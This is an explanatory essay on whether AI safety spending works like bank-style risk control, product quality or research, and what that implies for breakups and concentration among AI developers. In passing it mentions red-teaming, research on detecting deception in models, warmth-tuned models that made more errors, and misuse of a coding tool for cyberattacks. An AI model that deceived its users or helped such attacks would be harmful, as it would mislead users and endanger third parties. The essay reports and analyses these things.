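# Is AI safety spending risk control, product quality or research?

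## What kind of spending AI safety is, and why the answer matters

AI safety spending is the money, computing power, staff time and speed that a developer gives up to make its AI systems less likely to cause harm. Economists have long studied similar spending in other industries. Banks hold capital against losses, manufacturers pay for reliable products, and firms of many kinds pay for research. Each kind of spending has its own literature on how competition affects it, and the conclusions differ between literatures. Anyone who wants to know whether AI would be safer with a few large developers or many small ones therefore has to ask which kind of spending AI safety most resembles, if any.

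### A breakup and its forecasts

The question matters in practice when a government considers breaking up an integrated AI company, one that owns several stages of the supply chain. Ramzanali (2025) contrasts today's AI boom with the dot-com boom, when internet companies and the firms that built their infrastructure were in separate sectors. Today's companies are integrated or tied to one another across chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Microsoft, Google and Amazon invest in developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, then book the developers' spending on cloud services as revenue. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Tech Policy Press) describes this arrangement as one of the financial loops behind an AI bubble.

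Critics of this arrangement propose structural separation, a rule that stops a company from owning more than one stage. In *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, the AI Now Institute suggests keeping cloud companies out of the market for foundation models (large general models that others build applications on), making the big technology companies sell their cloud businesses, or barring chip designers from investing in AI developers.

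In October 2026 Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic US representative, included a version of the idea in a proposed system of federal charters for AI companies. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The proposal is a framework, not yet a bill, and does not define "AI company". In *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), Jayapal's office presents this separation and safety testing as parts of one remedy for a "dangerous race to the bottom", and cites national bank charters as one model for the system.

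Courts can also order breakups, but two federal judges recently declined to break up Google after finding that it held illegal monopolies, one in online search and the other in advertising technology. Hendrix (2026) recounts both cases in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* and interviews Mihir Kshirsagar, who leads a technology policy clinic at Princeton. Kshirsagar thinks that enforcers worked hard to prove the monopolies but not hard enough on the case for a remedy. For an AI company, a full case for a remedy would include a forecast of what the separated businesses would do about safety.

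Suppose a company has to sell its data centres and keep only its models. A bank regulator might expect the model business to become less careful, since it may now earn less and so have less to lose if an accident closes it. Someone who had worked on car reliability would ask who buys the models and whether those buyers can tell a safe one from an unsafe one. A former manager of an industrial laboratory might be unsure, because a smaller company has less money for long projects but more reason to look for a discovery that would set it apart. All three could know the AI industry equally well and still disagree, because each compares it to a different field.

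### Six activities

Safety spending pays for quite different kinds of work, which can usefully be divided into six activities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discuss the elements of these activities in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence prepared with the help of more than 100 experts.

- Safety training changes how the model itself behaves. Developers remove harmful material from the training data, reward answers that human raters approve of, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests even when a user tries to trick it.
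- Pre-release evaluation measures what a model can do, and how it tends to behave, before customers get it. Developers run standard tests, known as benchmarks, and they practise red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack the model to find its weak points.
- Misuse filters and monitoring work while customers use the model. Software screens requests and answers, and the developer can cut off users who show signs of malicious intent. Filters take extra computing power, so their cost grows with use.
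- Security keeps outsiders from stealing or tampering with the model. Several developers have published safety frameworks that demand stricter security as a model's capabilities become more dangerous.
- Alignment and interpretability research looks for methods that nobody has yet. Alignment research seeks ways to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, and interpretability research tries to explain how a model's internal workings produce its answers.
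- Delaying or pausing work means holding back a release, or stopping training, until the developer has better safeguards or better evidence. The developer pays in lost revenue and in ground lost to rivals.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to count delay as safety spending, even though nobody pays for it directly. In the paper's economic model, each AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, making models more capable, and safety research, during a period when AI increasingly speeds up AI research. The calculation assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe when three companies race, a judgement taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If every company raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance falls to 53.6 percent. If they all slow to the pace that would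 serve their joint interest, it falls to 4.1 percent. None of these numbers is an estimate of real risk, but slowing down accounts for most of the risk reduction in the model, and a definition of safety spending that counted only research budgets would leave it out.

Delay is also the activity that conflicts most directly with competition law. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they can slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat" is business slang for a barrier that keeps rivals out. A joint pause could protect the public, the companies' profits, or both.

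### Market structure and rents

Market structure means how many firms compete in a market, how large each is and how easily others can enter. A market is concentrated when a few firms make most of the sales. Entry into frontier AI is expensive. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and report that such costs have grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. A separation of the kind Jayapal proposes would not immediately add any model developers, because it splits a company between stages of production without changing the number of firms at each stage. Concentration among developers would fall only later, and only if newcomers found it easier to rent computing power from a cloud company that no longer had its own models to favour.

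Rents are profits above the level that a firm needs to stay in the market. If a developer needs $8 billion a year to pay its staff and suppliers and give its investors an ordinary return, and it takes in $10 billion, it earns a rent of $2 billion. A firm can have large sales or a high valuation without earning rents. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026, as Tech Policy Press notes, but that paper gain reflects what investors expect Anthropic to be worth and is weak evidence of what Anthropic earns now. Rents tend to shrink when rivals enter, so they are often found in concentrated markets. But even a firm with no competitors may earn very little above its costs if newcomers could easily take its customers.

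### Three categories

Prudential risk control is spending that lowers the chance or the cost of the firm's own failure. The usual example is bank capital, since a bank that funds more of its lending with shareholders' money can absorb larger losses before it fails. In economists' franchise-value models, rents can also make a bank careful, because it would lose its future profits if it failed. By this reasoning, Jayapal's framework would give AI developers a reason to be careful, because they would have to renew their charters every ten years and could be shut down for endangering the public. But the framework's separation rule may weaken that incentive by making a charter worth less.

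Product quality is a property of the product that buyers value and will pay for, such as the reliability of a car. The effect of concentration on quality depends on who buys and what they can see. A hospital that can compare several chatbots and switch between them gives every supplier a reason to reduce errors, but only if the comparison reveals those errors, which it may not. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice. These models scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, so a hospital that chose by benchmark would have had no reason to avoid them.

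Research is spending that produces new knowledge, which people can use repeatedly without depleting it. Market concentration could in theory raise or lower the incentive to do research. A large firm can apply a discovery across more sales, and it has fewer rivals who might copy it. But a newcomer can use a discovery to win customers it never had, while a monopolist's new profits would partly replace its old ones. Competitors may also benefit from safety research. If one developer publishes a better way to detect deception in models, the others can use it without having paid for the research.

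Economists who model AI companies define safety differently, and their results differ accordingly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) comes close to treating it as product quality. In the paper, one provider supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. Their chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations, and such accidents cost the agencies money. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others, whose losses it ignores. The provider may invest too little, because its fees bring in only part of the benefit. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes.

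*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which the main risk is catastrophe. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could do a wide range of mental work at or beyond human level. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. This does not contradict Tsoy's result, because the two results involve different harms and different comparisons. Tsoy compares the agencies' spending with what would be most profitable for the industry, while Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors compare markets with more and fewer firms. Neither result shows the effect of competition on "AI safety" in general.

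### From a category to a forecast

The step from "AI safety is this kind of spending" to "so a breakup will have this effect" rests on three premises:

1. Safety spending belongs mainly to one category.
2. Each category responds to market structure in a characteristic way.
3. That response carries over from other industries to AI.

If all of these premises hold, a regulator can classify safety spending, look up what economists have found about that category, and forecast the effect of a breakup or merger. This shortcut is attractive because direct studies of AI firms are lacking. The following sections test each premise, and there are reasons to doubt all of them.

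A filter that stops an image generator from producing sexual pictures of real people without their consent may protect the developer from lawsuits and reassure employers and schools that buy the service. It also protects the people in the pictures, who may not be customers. Bengio and colleagues use such images as an example of harm to third parties, which companies may have too little reason to prevent. The filter could therefore count as prudential risk control, product quality, and a possible fourth category, reducing harm to outsiders. The answer might also change with the law, since a developer that faces no lawsuits has one less reason to install the filter.

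Even a correct label would be of little use if firms within a category behaved differently from one another. For example, competition might improve quality in one industry but worsen it in another because customers in the second could not judge what they were buying. A regulator who knew that AI safety spending counted as product quality would still need to find out what AI customers can judge.

Results from banking may not always carry over to AI. A bank that holds more capital is more likely to survive, even if other banks' failures can still hurt it. An AI developer that takes every precaution could still lose everything in a catastrophe that a rival causes. Dziuda gives this as a reason why firms might keep racing even after the expected value of reaching artificial general intelligence has turned negative: a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they had stayed in the market,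 so they may as well try to win. For harms of that kind, large rents may encourage much less caution in an AI developer than in a bank.

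## Safety as prudential risk control

Prudential risk control covers only the firm's own losses. A bank that checks its borrowers protects its shareholders' money, and an AI developer that guards its model against theft protects an expensive asset. The same work can protect outsiders, but a purely prudent firm would ignore that benefit when deciding how much to spend.

### Preventing losses and limiting them

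Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker divided spending on risk control into two kinds in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). Self-protection lowers the probability of a loss, and self-insurance makes the loss smaller if it happens. A ban on smoking in a warehouse is self-protection because it makes a fire less likely. Sprinklers are self-insurance because they limit what a fire destroys.

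A bank's risk managers reduce both the likelihood and the size of losses. They turn away weak borrowers, so fewer loans go bad, and they cap lending to any one customer, so the bank loses less on each bad loan. Bank capital is harder to classify, because it neither prevents bad loans nor reduces the loss on them. But if the loss in question is the bank's failure, capital is self-protection, because it makes that failure less likely.

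AI safety work divides in a similar way. Safety training and pre-release evaluation are mostly self-protection. Monitoring is partly self-insurance, because a developer that notices an attack quickly can cut off the attackers before they do much damage. Cash that a developer holds in case of lawsuits works like bank capital.

The distinction matters when a firm buys insurance. If the probability of a loss is p, a fair price for each dollar of cover is p/(1 − p), which is about 11 cents when p is 10 percent and 5 cents when p is 5 percent. A firm can therefore get cheaper cover through self-protection, but only if the insurer can observe it. Otherwise the price stays the same whatever the firm does, and insurance weakens the incentive to prevent losses, as Healthcare Economist explains in summarizing Ehrlich and Becker. An insurer would find it much harder to judge whether a developer's red-teaming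 was thorough than to count sprinklers.

### The no-gambling condition

Franchise value is the present value of the future rents that a firm would lose if it failed or a regulator shut it down. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) describes it as "intangible capital", which can substitute for ordinary capital. In the paper's model, a bank can invest its deposits prudently or gamble with them. The gamble has a lower average return than the prudent investment but pays more if it succeeds. At the end of each period, a regulator inspects the bank and closes it if it cannot repay its depositors.

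Suppose a bank will owe its depositors 100 at the end of the year. Prudent loans would bring in 110 and leave a profit of 10. A gamble would bring in 120 with a probability of 90 percent and nothing otherwise, or 108 on average. The gamble is the worse investment, but it gives the owners an average profit of 18 (90 percent of 20) because the depositors or their insurer bear the loss if it fails. The owners therefore expect to make 8 more this year by gambling.

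Owners who gamble also risk the bank's future profits. If a prudent bank can earn 10 every year from next year on, and its owners discount the future at 10 percent a year, its franchise value is 100. The gamble raises the probability of losing this value by 10 percentage points, which is an expected loss of 10. This exceeds the gain of 8 from gambling, so the owners do better by being cautious.

To put this generally, let C be this year's profit from caution, G the average profit from gambling, p the added probability of failure and F the franchise value, discounted to the present. A careful bank is worth C + F to its owners. A bank that gambles once is worth G + (1 − p)F, since it keeps its future only if it survives. Caution is at least as good when

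C + F ≥ G + (1 − p)F,

which simplifies to

G − C ≤ pF.

The no-gambling condition holds when the one-period gain from gambling is no more than the added probability of failure times the discounted franchise value.

Competition lowers the bank's franchise value, F. If rival banks force it to pay depositors more, and its yearly profit from caution falls from 10 to 6, F falls to 60. The expected loss from gambling is then only 6, so a gain of 8 makes the gamble worthwhile. With these numbers, the bank needs an F of at least 80 to stay prudent. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that when competition for deposits is strong enough, banks will gamble unless a regulator intervenes. They assume that the government insures deposits, but report that their main results also hold without insurance.

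Limiting the number of banks might not be enough to ensure prudence. It would raise franchise values, but a bank that meant to gamble would still want to offer higher interest than its rivals, because it would expect to earn more on each deposit. Hellmann and colleagues therefore favour a ceiling on deposit rates, combined with capital requirements. They also suggest "speed limits" on a bank's growth, which would make gambling less profitable but hold back good banks too. Similarly, an AI developer that skipped tests could release its model sooner and take customers from careful rivals, even in a market with only three or four firms. An agreed pause would reduce the temptation to skip tests, roughly as a speed limit reduces a bank's temptation to gamble.

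In the model, new banks enter only if their expected franchise value covers their setup costs. High entry costs therefore protect existing banks' rents, and if entry costs are too low, the government can charge for a licence. Leading AI models are very expensive to develop, so franchise values in AI might survive a good deal of competition policy.

Other banking models predict the opposite. In John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló's (2005) model, for example, competition between banks lowers the interest that borrowers pay, which leads them to take fewer risks.

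### Capital requirements and mandated safety spending

Regulators usually try to discourage gambling by making owners put more of their own money into the bank. Suppose the owners in the example must put in 10, which they lose if the bank fails. A 10 percent probability of failure then costs them another 1 on average. Hellmann and colleagues call this the capital-at-risk effect.

But capital is expensive for owners who could earn more elsewhere, and this yearly cost reduces the bank's future profits. If the extra capital costs the owners 0.5 a year, franchise value falls from 100 to 95, and the expected loss from gambling rises from 10 to 10.5. If it costs them 2 a year, franchise value falls to 80 and the expected loss from gambling drops to 9, so the rule makes gambling more attractive. Hellmann and colleagues find that the harm to franchise value outweighs the capital-at-risk effect when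 owners care enough about the future. A requirement that applies to all banks can also reduce franchise values by raising the price of capital.

This is a reason for caution about rules that force AI developers to spend more on safety. Bank owners keep their capital if the bank survives, so capital gives them more to lose by gambling, but money spent on testing is gone whether or not an accident follows. A testing mandate that cost 2 a year would lower the franchise value in the example to 80 without putting anything new at stake. The expected loss from gambling would then fall to 8, just enough to deter it.

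The mandate could still be worthwhile, because tests find dangerous flaws. But lower rents would weaken a developer's incentive to take precautions that a regulator cannot specify or check, such as having evaluators look hard for problems. The effect would be smaller if all developers faced the same rule and passed some of the cost on to customers. Banks in the model similarly pay depositors less when capital requirements rise.

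Regulators could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets, which is closer to a bank capital requirement. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doubts that this would help. If a firm must close when its assets fall below a threshold, raising the threshold brings it closer to closure and adds to its financial distress. He also thinks that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This is only an intuition, but it fits the no-gambling condition, because $80 billion may be small compared with what these men expect to gain from winning the race.

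### Evidence from banks

Michael Keeley tested the franchise-value argument in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), using data on large American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1970 to 1986. He could not observe franchise value directly, so he used Tobin's q, the ratio of the market value of a company's assets to their value in its accounts. A ratio above one suggests that investors expect the company to earn rents. He then examined how much capital the companies held, measured at market values, and how much interest they paid on large certificates of deposit. Most of these certificates were uninsured, so investors who feared that a bank would fail would demand higher interest.

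Companies with a higher q held more capital and paid lower interest, consistent with the argument. Keeley also linked the fall in q to state laws that let banks expand and compete more freely. Hellmann and colleagues cite his work as evidence that such reforms reduced franchise values and contributed to the bank failures of the 1980s.

The result for interest rates is the more persuasive of the two, because a company's share price enters both q and the market value of its capital, which makes some correlation between them almost automatic. Evidence from this period is also hard to interpret in general. Financial reforms often reduced banks' profits and allowed them to try risky new activities at the same time, as Hellmann and colleagues note in their account of the East Asian crises, so banks might have taken more risks even if their franchise values had not changed.

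Safety teams in AI companies are more like a bank's risk-management department than its capital. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent these departments were at large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. The index included factors such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced the board's risk committee was.

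Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis of 2007–08 had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during the crisis. They also had lower tail risk, measured by the average fall in a company's shares on its worst trading days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

A cautious board might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans for other reasons, so the risk department may not be the only cause of safer lending. Still, the study gives some support to the idea that a safety team needs authority as well as money. An AI developer could double its safety budget and gain little if the head of safety had no power to delay a release. But Ellul and Yerramilli did not study whether competition weakens or strengthens such departments, so a regulator cannot use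 their results to predict what a breakup would do to safety teams.

### What an AI developer has to lose

Capital in the ordinary sense is what a company's owners would have left if it sold its assets and paid its debts. A young AI developer may have little capital beyond the cash from its investors. Anthropic filed a prospectus for a stock market listing in October 2026. It reported revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The loss does not measure how much cash the company used, because it includes changes in the value of financial instruments, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*.

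Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI over terms that run into 2029. These commitments are more like a bank's debts than its capital. Customers pay Anthropic mostly by usage, while many of its computing costs are fixed. Slow growth could therefore lead it to default under its financing agreements, according to the prospectus as reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

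Most of what the owners could lose is therefore franchise value. Anthropic's value could exceed $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If nearly all of that value is expected future profits, a rise of one percentage point in the probability of failure would cost the owners about $10 billion on average. Under the no-gambling condition, this gives them a strong reason for caution, even though the company still reports large losses.

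However, a firm can also go bankrupt because its profits are too low. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that includes both risks. If accidents are the main threat, the firm may take even more care than would be best for society. If low profits are the main threat, it takes too little, because spending money on precautions brings bankruptcy closer. Trout thinks many AI startups worry more about falling behind their rivals than about rare accidents.

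This can reverse the effect of franchise value. Suppose skipping three months of testing would raise a developer's risk of a ruinous accident by 10 percentage points but lower its risk of being driven out of business by rivals by 12 points. Skipping the tests would then make the developer more likely to survive, and the higher its franchise value, the stronger its reason to skip them.

Trout cites studies that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with low operating margins, including airlines. Fear of bankruptcy could explain this, but so could a lack of money for maintenance and training. Either way, a breakup could reduce safety if it left an AI model business with thin margins and large computing bills.

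### Whether an accident would end the rents

In Hellmann and colleagues' model, the regulator always closes a bank whose gamble fails. AI developers face no comparable regulator, although Jayapal's proposed charters would create something like one. Without one, a developer might keep part of its rents after a serious accident. If an accident would destroy only half of a franchise value of 100, a 10 percent chance of one costs the owners 5 on average, which is too little to deter a gamble that gains them 8.

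Small incidents do not seem to drive customers away. NDTV Profit reports that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 targets, a few of them successfully. In the first half of 2026, the company's revenue was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025. A catastrophe might have a very different effect, and customers may have cared less about this attack because they were not its victims. Economists who study reputation use much the same algebra as the no-gambling condition, but in their models the firm is punished by customers leaving rather than by a regulator closing it.

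Nuclear power raises the opposite problem, since an accident at one firm can destroy the rents of others. Trout notes that Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years after the 2011 Fukushima accident. A major AI accident might turn the public and governments against all developers, including careful ones. If a rival had a 30 percent chance of causing such an accident, a developer with a franchise value of 100 could expect to keep only 70 even if it were careful. The expected loss from a gamble with a 10 percent risk of failure would then be 7 instead of 10, again less than a gain of 8.

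Firms that share this danger have a reason to police one another. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and reports on them. Operators must belong to it to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, which its policyholders own, and the inspections affect their premiums. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, could be the beginning of such a system but is still very far from being one. Mutual inspection would presumably be easier among a few large developers than among many small ones, which is an argument for concentration that does not depend on the size of each firm's rents.

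### Who else might pay

Deposit insurance protects savers if their bank fails, so they have little reason to ask what the bank does with their money. Shareholders in AI developers have no such guarantee and can lose everything they invested, which gives them a reason to monitor what the company does. But they also profit when a gamble succeeds, so they may be less cautious than an uninsured depositor.

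The nearest equivalent to deposit insurance for AI developers may be the hope of a government rescue. If a government considers a developer vital to the economy or national security, it might support the company with loans or contracts after a disaster. Economists call the carelessness this hope encourages "charity hazard". Trout thinks the danger is growing in AI, but notes that a public backlash would make a rescue less likely. His brief look at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggests that the companies responsible received little charity, although they relied on the government's emergency services.

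A formal guarantee exists only as a proposal. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) suggested that the government require developers to buy indemnity from it, at fees that rise with their risk. Experts, including the developers, would estimate that risk under a scoring method that rewards honest answers. Unlike a flat fee, these fees would give developers a reason to be careful. Hellmann and colleagues make a similar suggestion about deposit insurance, but expect regulators to struggle to sort banks into risk classes.

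Private insurers cover little of the danger. OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The company was considering using investors' money to pay for lawsuits. Businesses often call this self-insurance, but Ehrlich and Becker use that term for spending that makes a loss smaller, which this does not do. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Insurance therefore does little to make developers careless about catastrophes, but it also gives them little incentive to prevent one.

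A developer might also be careless because it could never pay for the harm it caused. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. A company with $1 billion that causes $20 billion of damage loses only $1 billion, so it has less reason to prevent the damage than if it had to pay the full amount. Trout cites strong evidence of this effect among firms that pollute, and some evidence that compulsory insurance reduces it.

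In his 2025 paper, he considers whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. He finds it very implausible that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be judgment-proof against such a claim, since each has net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Many startups probably would be. OpenAI and Anthropic were uncertain cases on their 2025 finances, because it was unclear whether they could raise money from investors after a disaster. Anthropic's expected value has since risen so much that $20 billion would be about 2 percent of it, but an accident that costly might also scare investors away.

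Trout discloses in a summary of the paper that he works for a company that insures AI risks, but says he finished the research before he joined it. The finding weakens the usual case for compulsory insurance, though he still supports compulsory insurance on other grounds. He writes that the finding surprised him, because he and the legal scholar Gabriel Weil had earlier treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem. The disagreement between the earlier and later views is partly about the size of the harm. Alphabet could pay $20 billion, but no company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Trout's 2024 paper describes "an extreme judgment-proof problem" for such events, and the later paper does not refute this.

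The finding is also relevant to company breakups. If a court separated Google's AI models from the rest of Alphabet, the new company might be unable to pay a claim that Alphabet could pay easily. Its owners would have less to lose from an accident that led to such a claim, even if the number of competing developers stayed the same.

Being able to pay matters only if the law makes the developer liable. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out that California's new AI safety law, S.B. 53, caps financial penalties at $1 million and, unlike an earlier bill, does not focus on liability for harm. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, but proving that the developer was legally responsible could be difficult if a criminal had misused the model. A developer worth $1 trillion could therefore lose very little even if it caused great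 harm.

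## Safety as product quality

Even if the courts don't penalize an AI developer for an unsafe model, customers can buy from someone else. They can also pay more for a safer model. Safety counts as product quality only to the extent that customers will do either. If a law firm would pay $3,000 a year more for a model that invents fewer court cases, the improvement is worth $3,000 a year as product quality. Judges also benefit from seeing fewer invented cases, but the developer cannot charge them for it.

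Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield gave an early statement of this view in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They say that market forces, along with liability and regulation, can lead a company to develop AI responsibly. Market forces can do this because customers generally prefer products that do not harm them. But they also argue that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety, partly because customers often cannot tell how safe a system is.

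### What buyers can observe

Economists sort a product's attributes by when buyers learn about them. Buyers can check a search attribute, such as the size of a car's boot, before they pay. They discover an experience attribute, such as fuel consumption, by using the product. They cannot verify a credence attribute even after using the product. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair still does not know whether the repair was necessary. Phillip Nelson distinguished search from experience attributes in 1970, and Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence attributes in 1973.

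AI models have attributes of all these kinds. A business can compare prices, speed and published benchmark scores before it signs a contract. After a few weeks of use, it will know how often a model refuses reasonable requests or makes mistakes that its staff notice. It will probably never know how hard the developer's evaluators looked for dangerous capabilities, or whether the model would resist a skilled attacker who has not yet tried. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) gives safety features as an example of attributes that are difficult to detect even after purchase.

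Buyers have trouble judging how often a product fails when failures are rare, even if each failure is obvious. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 conversations, and a clinic holds 2,000 conversations with it a year. The clinic has about a 2 percent chance of seeing a failure in any year, or about 10 percent with a chatbot that fails five times as often. Most clinics would see no failures from either product and would have no reason to prefer the safer one.

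An attribute can move from one group to another. If an independent laboratory tested both chatbots on a million conversations and published the results, clinics could check the failure rate before they bought. Crash-test ratings did much the same for cars.

### The marginal buyer and the average buyer

A seller with market power may neglect a safeguard that its customers value highly, even if they understand it perfectly. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, explains that a monopolist charging everyone the same price can raise it only as far as the marginal buyer, the one who would leave if the price rose slightly, will accept. The firm therefore has no reason to consider how much more its keener customers would pay for better quality. A planner maximizing total benefit would instead use the average value that all buyers place on quality.

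Suppose three businesses each pay 100 for access to a model, and none of them would pay more. A new safeguard would cost the developer 20 in total. The businesses value it at 30, 20 and 2. To keep all three customers, the developer can raise the price by only 2. It would collect 6 and spend 20, so it doesn't add the safeguard, although the safeguard is worth 52 to its customers. Raising the price by 20 would bring in 40 more from two of the businesses but lose the 100 that the third pays.

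In general, a monopolist with x customers compares the cost of a safeguard with x times the marginal buyer's valuation, while the planner compares it with x times the average valuation. In the example, these amounts are 3 × 2 = 6 for the monopolist and 52 for the planner.

A monopolist can also provide too much quality. Suppose two enthusiasts would each pay 130 for the model and do not care about the safeguard, while a cautious hospital would pay 100 without it and 110 with it. The developer charges 100 at first. Adding the safeguard lets it charge 110 and collect 30 more in total, so it spends 20 on the safeguard, even though the safeguard is worth only 10 to the hospital and nothing to the enthusiasts. Monopoly is therefore bad for safety only when the customers closest to not buying care less about safety than the rest. That may be true of people who use a chatbot for fun and find its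 refusals annoying, but false of banks and hospitals that are still deciding whether to use AI at all.

The developer could solve the problem in the first example by selling two versions. If it charged 120 for the safer version and 100 for the basic one, two businesses would pay the extra 20 for the safeguard, bringing in 40. This is practical for filters and monitoring, which a developer can switch on only for some customers. It is harder for safety training, which changes the model itself. Selling two versions also doesn't protect outsiders, because a customer who intends to harm someone would choose the basic version.

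Competition can have a similar effect, since a rival could offer a safer model to the two businesses that want one. But each rival would also have marginal buyers, who in a competitive market are mostly customers thinking of switching. If those customers compare models by price and speed, developers will compete on those. To correct this, a regulator would need to know how much the average buyer values safety, which, as Spence points out, market prices do not reveal.

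### Reputation when quality is hidden

When buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, a seller can promise a careful product and deliver a careless one. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would prevent this if no court enforced the promise. In their model, customers share what they learn at no cost, and all of them abandon a firm that cheats. A firm still cheats if the price only just covers the cost of careful production, because it then loses nothing of value when its customers leave. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality they can check themselves.

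A firm stays honest only if it earns rents that it would lose by cheating. The idea goes back at least to Adam Smith. Klein and Leffler cite his remark that goldsmiths earn high wages because people trust them with precious metals.

Shapiro calculates how large the rents must be, in a working paper that became *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). Let c be the cost of serving a customer carefully for a year, c₀ the cost of supplying the worst product that a seller can get away with, and r the yearly interest rate. A firm that cheats saves c − c₀ once and then loses the customer. A careful firm goes on earning the price minus c every year. Honesty is at least as profitable when

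c − c₀ ≤ (price − c)/r,

which means that the price must be at least c + r(c − c₀).

If careful service costs 100, careless service costs 80 and the interest rate is 10 percent, the price must be at least 102 to keep the seller careful. At 102, the seller earns 2 a year from each customer. That income is worth 20 today, which equals what the seller would save by providing careless service.

This has the same form as the no-gambling condition of Hellmann and colleagues, with the value of future sales replacing a bank's franchise value. If competition pushes prices down towards costs, sellers therefore take less care over hidden quality, just as banks take less care over prudential risk control.

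The resemblance is even closer when buyers may not notice a drop in quality. The expected loss is then the value of future sales multiplied by the probability that buyers find out. If they notice carelessness only one time in ten, the premium in the example has to be 20 instead of 2, and the price has to be 120. If they never notice, no price is high enough. Higher rents can therefore make developers more careful about experience attributes, but not about true credence attributes.

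Delay has a similar effect. If buyers needed five years to discover a product's quality, Shapiro's formula would put the premium at about 12. A hidden flaw in a model's training might take that long to appear, and by then the developer would have replaced the model several times. Shapiro (1982) concludes more generally in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality only with a lag.

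A high price also makes cheating more tempting, because a dishonest firm can sell its carelessly made product to more people. Klein and Leffler find that, at an interest rate of 5 percent, a high enough price still keeps a firm honest unless cheating would increase its output by more than 20 times. Software companies can grow faster than factories, but a shortage of computing power would usually prevent growth on that scale.

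Rents of this kind can exist without a monopoly. Anyone can enter the market in Shapiro's model, but newcomers have no reputation and must at first accept the price of the worst product. In the example, a careful entrant would charge 80 for a service that costs 100, lose 20 in the first year and earn 2 in every later year. Its expected lifetime profit is zero, but once established it has a reputation worth protecting. A breakup that created more AI developers would weaken the incentive to protect that reputation only if it also drove prices closer to costs, or made it easier for a disgraced developer to start again under a new name.

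High fixed costs may help too. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) finds that higher fixed costs can lead to higher quality when buyers judge quality imperfectly even after using a product. Frontier models have very high fixed costs, but the result is theoretical and not specific to AI.

Separating a model business from its parent could also remove a reason for customers to trust its quality, without changing the number of model developers. *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* (Rasmusen, 2012) argues that a firm with a monopoly on one product can use its reputation there to make quality credible in another market, sometimes at a lower price than existing competitors charge. By this reasoning, customers might trust a model from a company that dominated office software, because disappointing them would put its software sales at risk.

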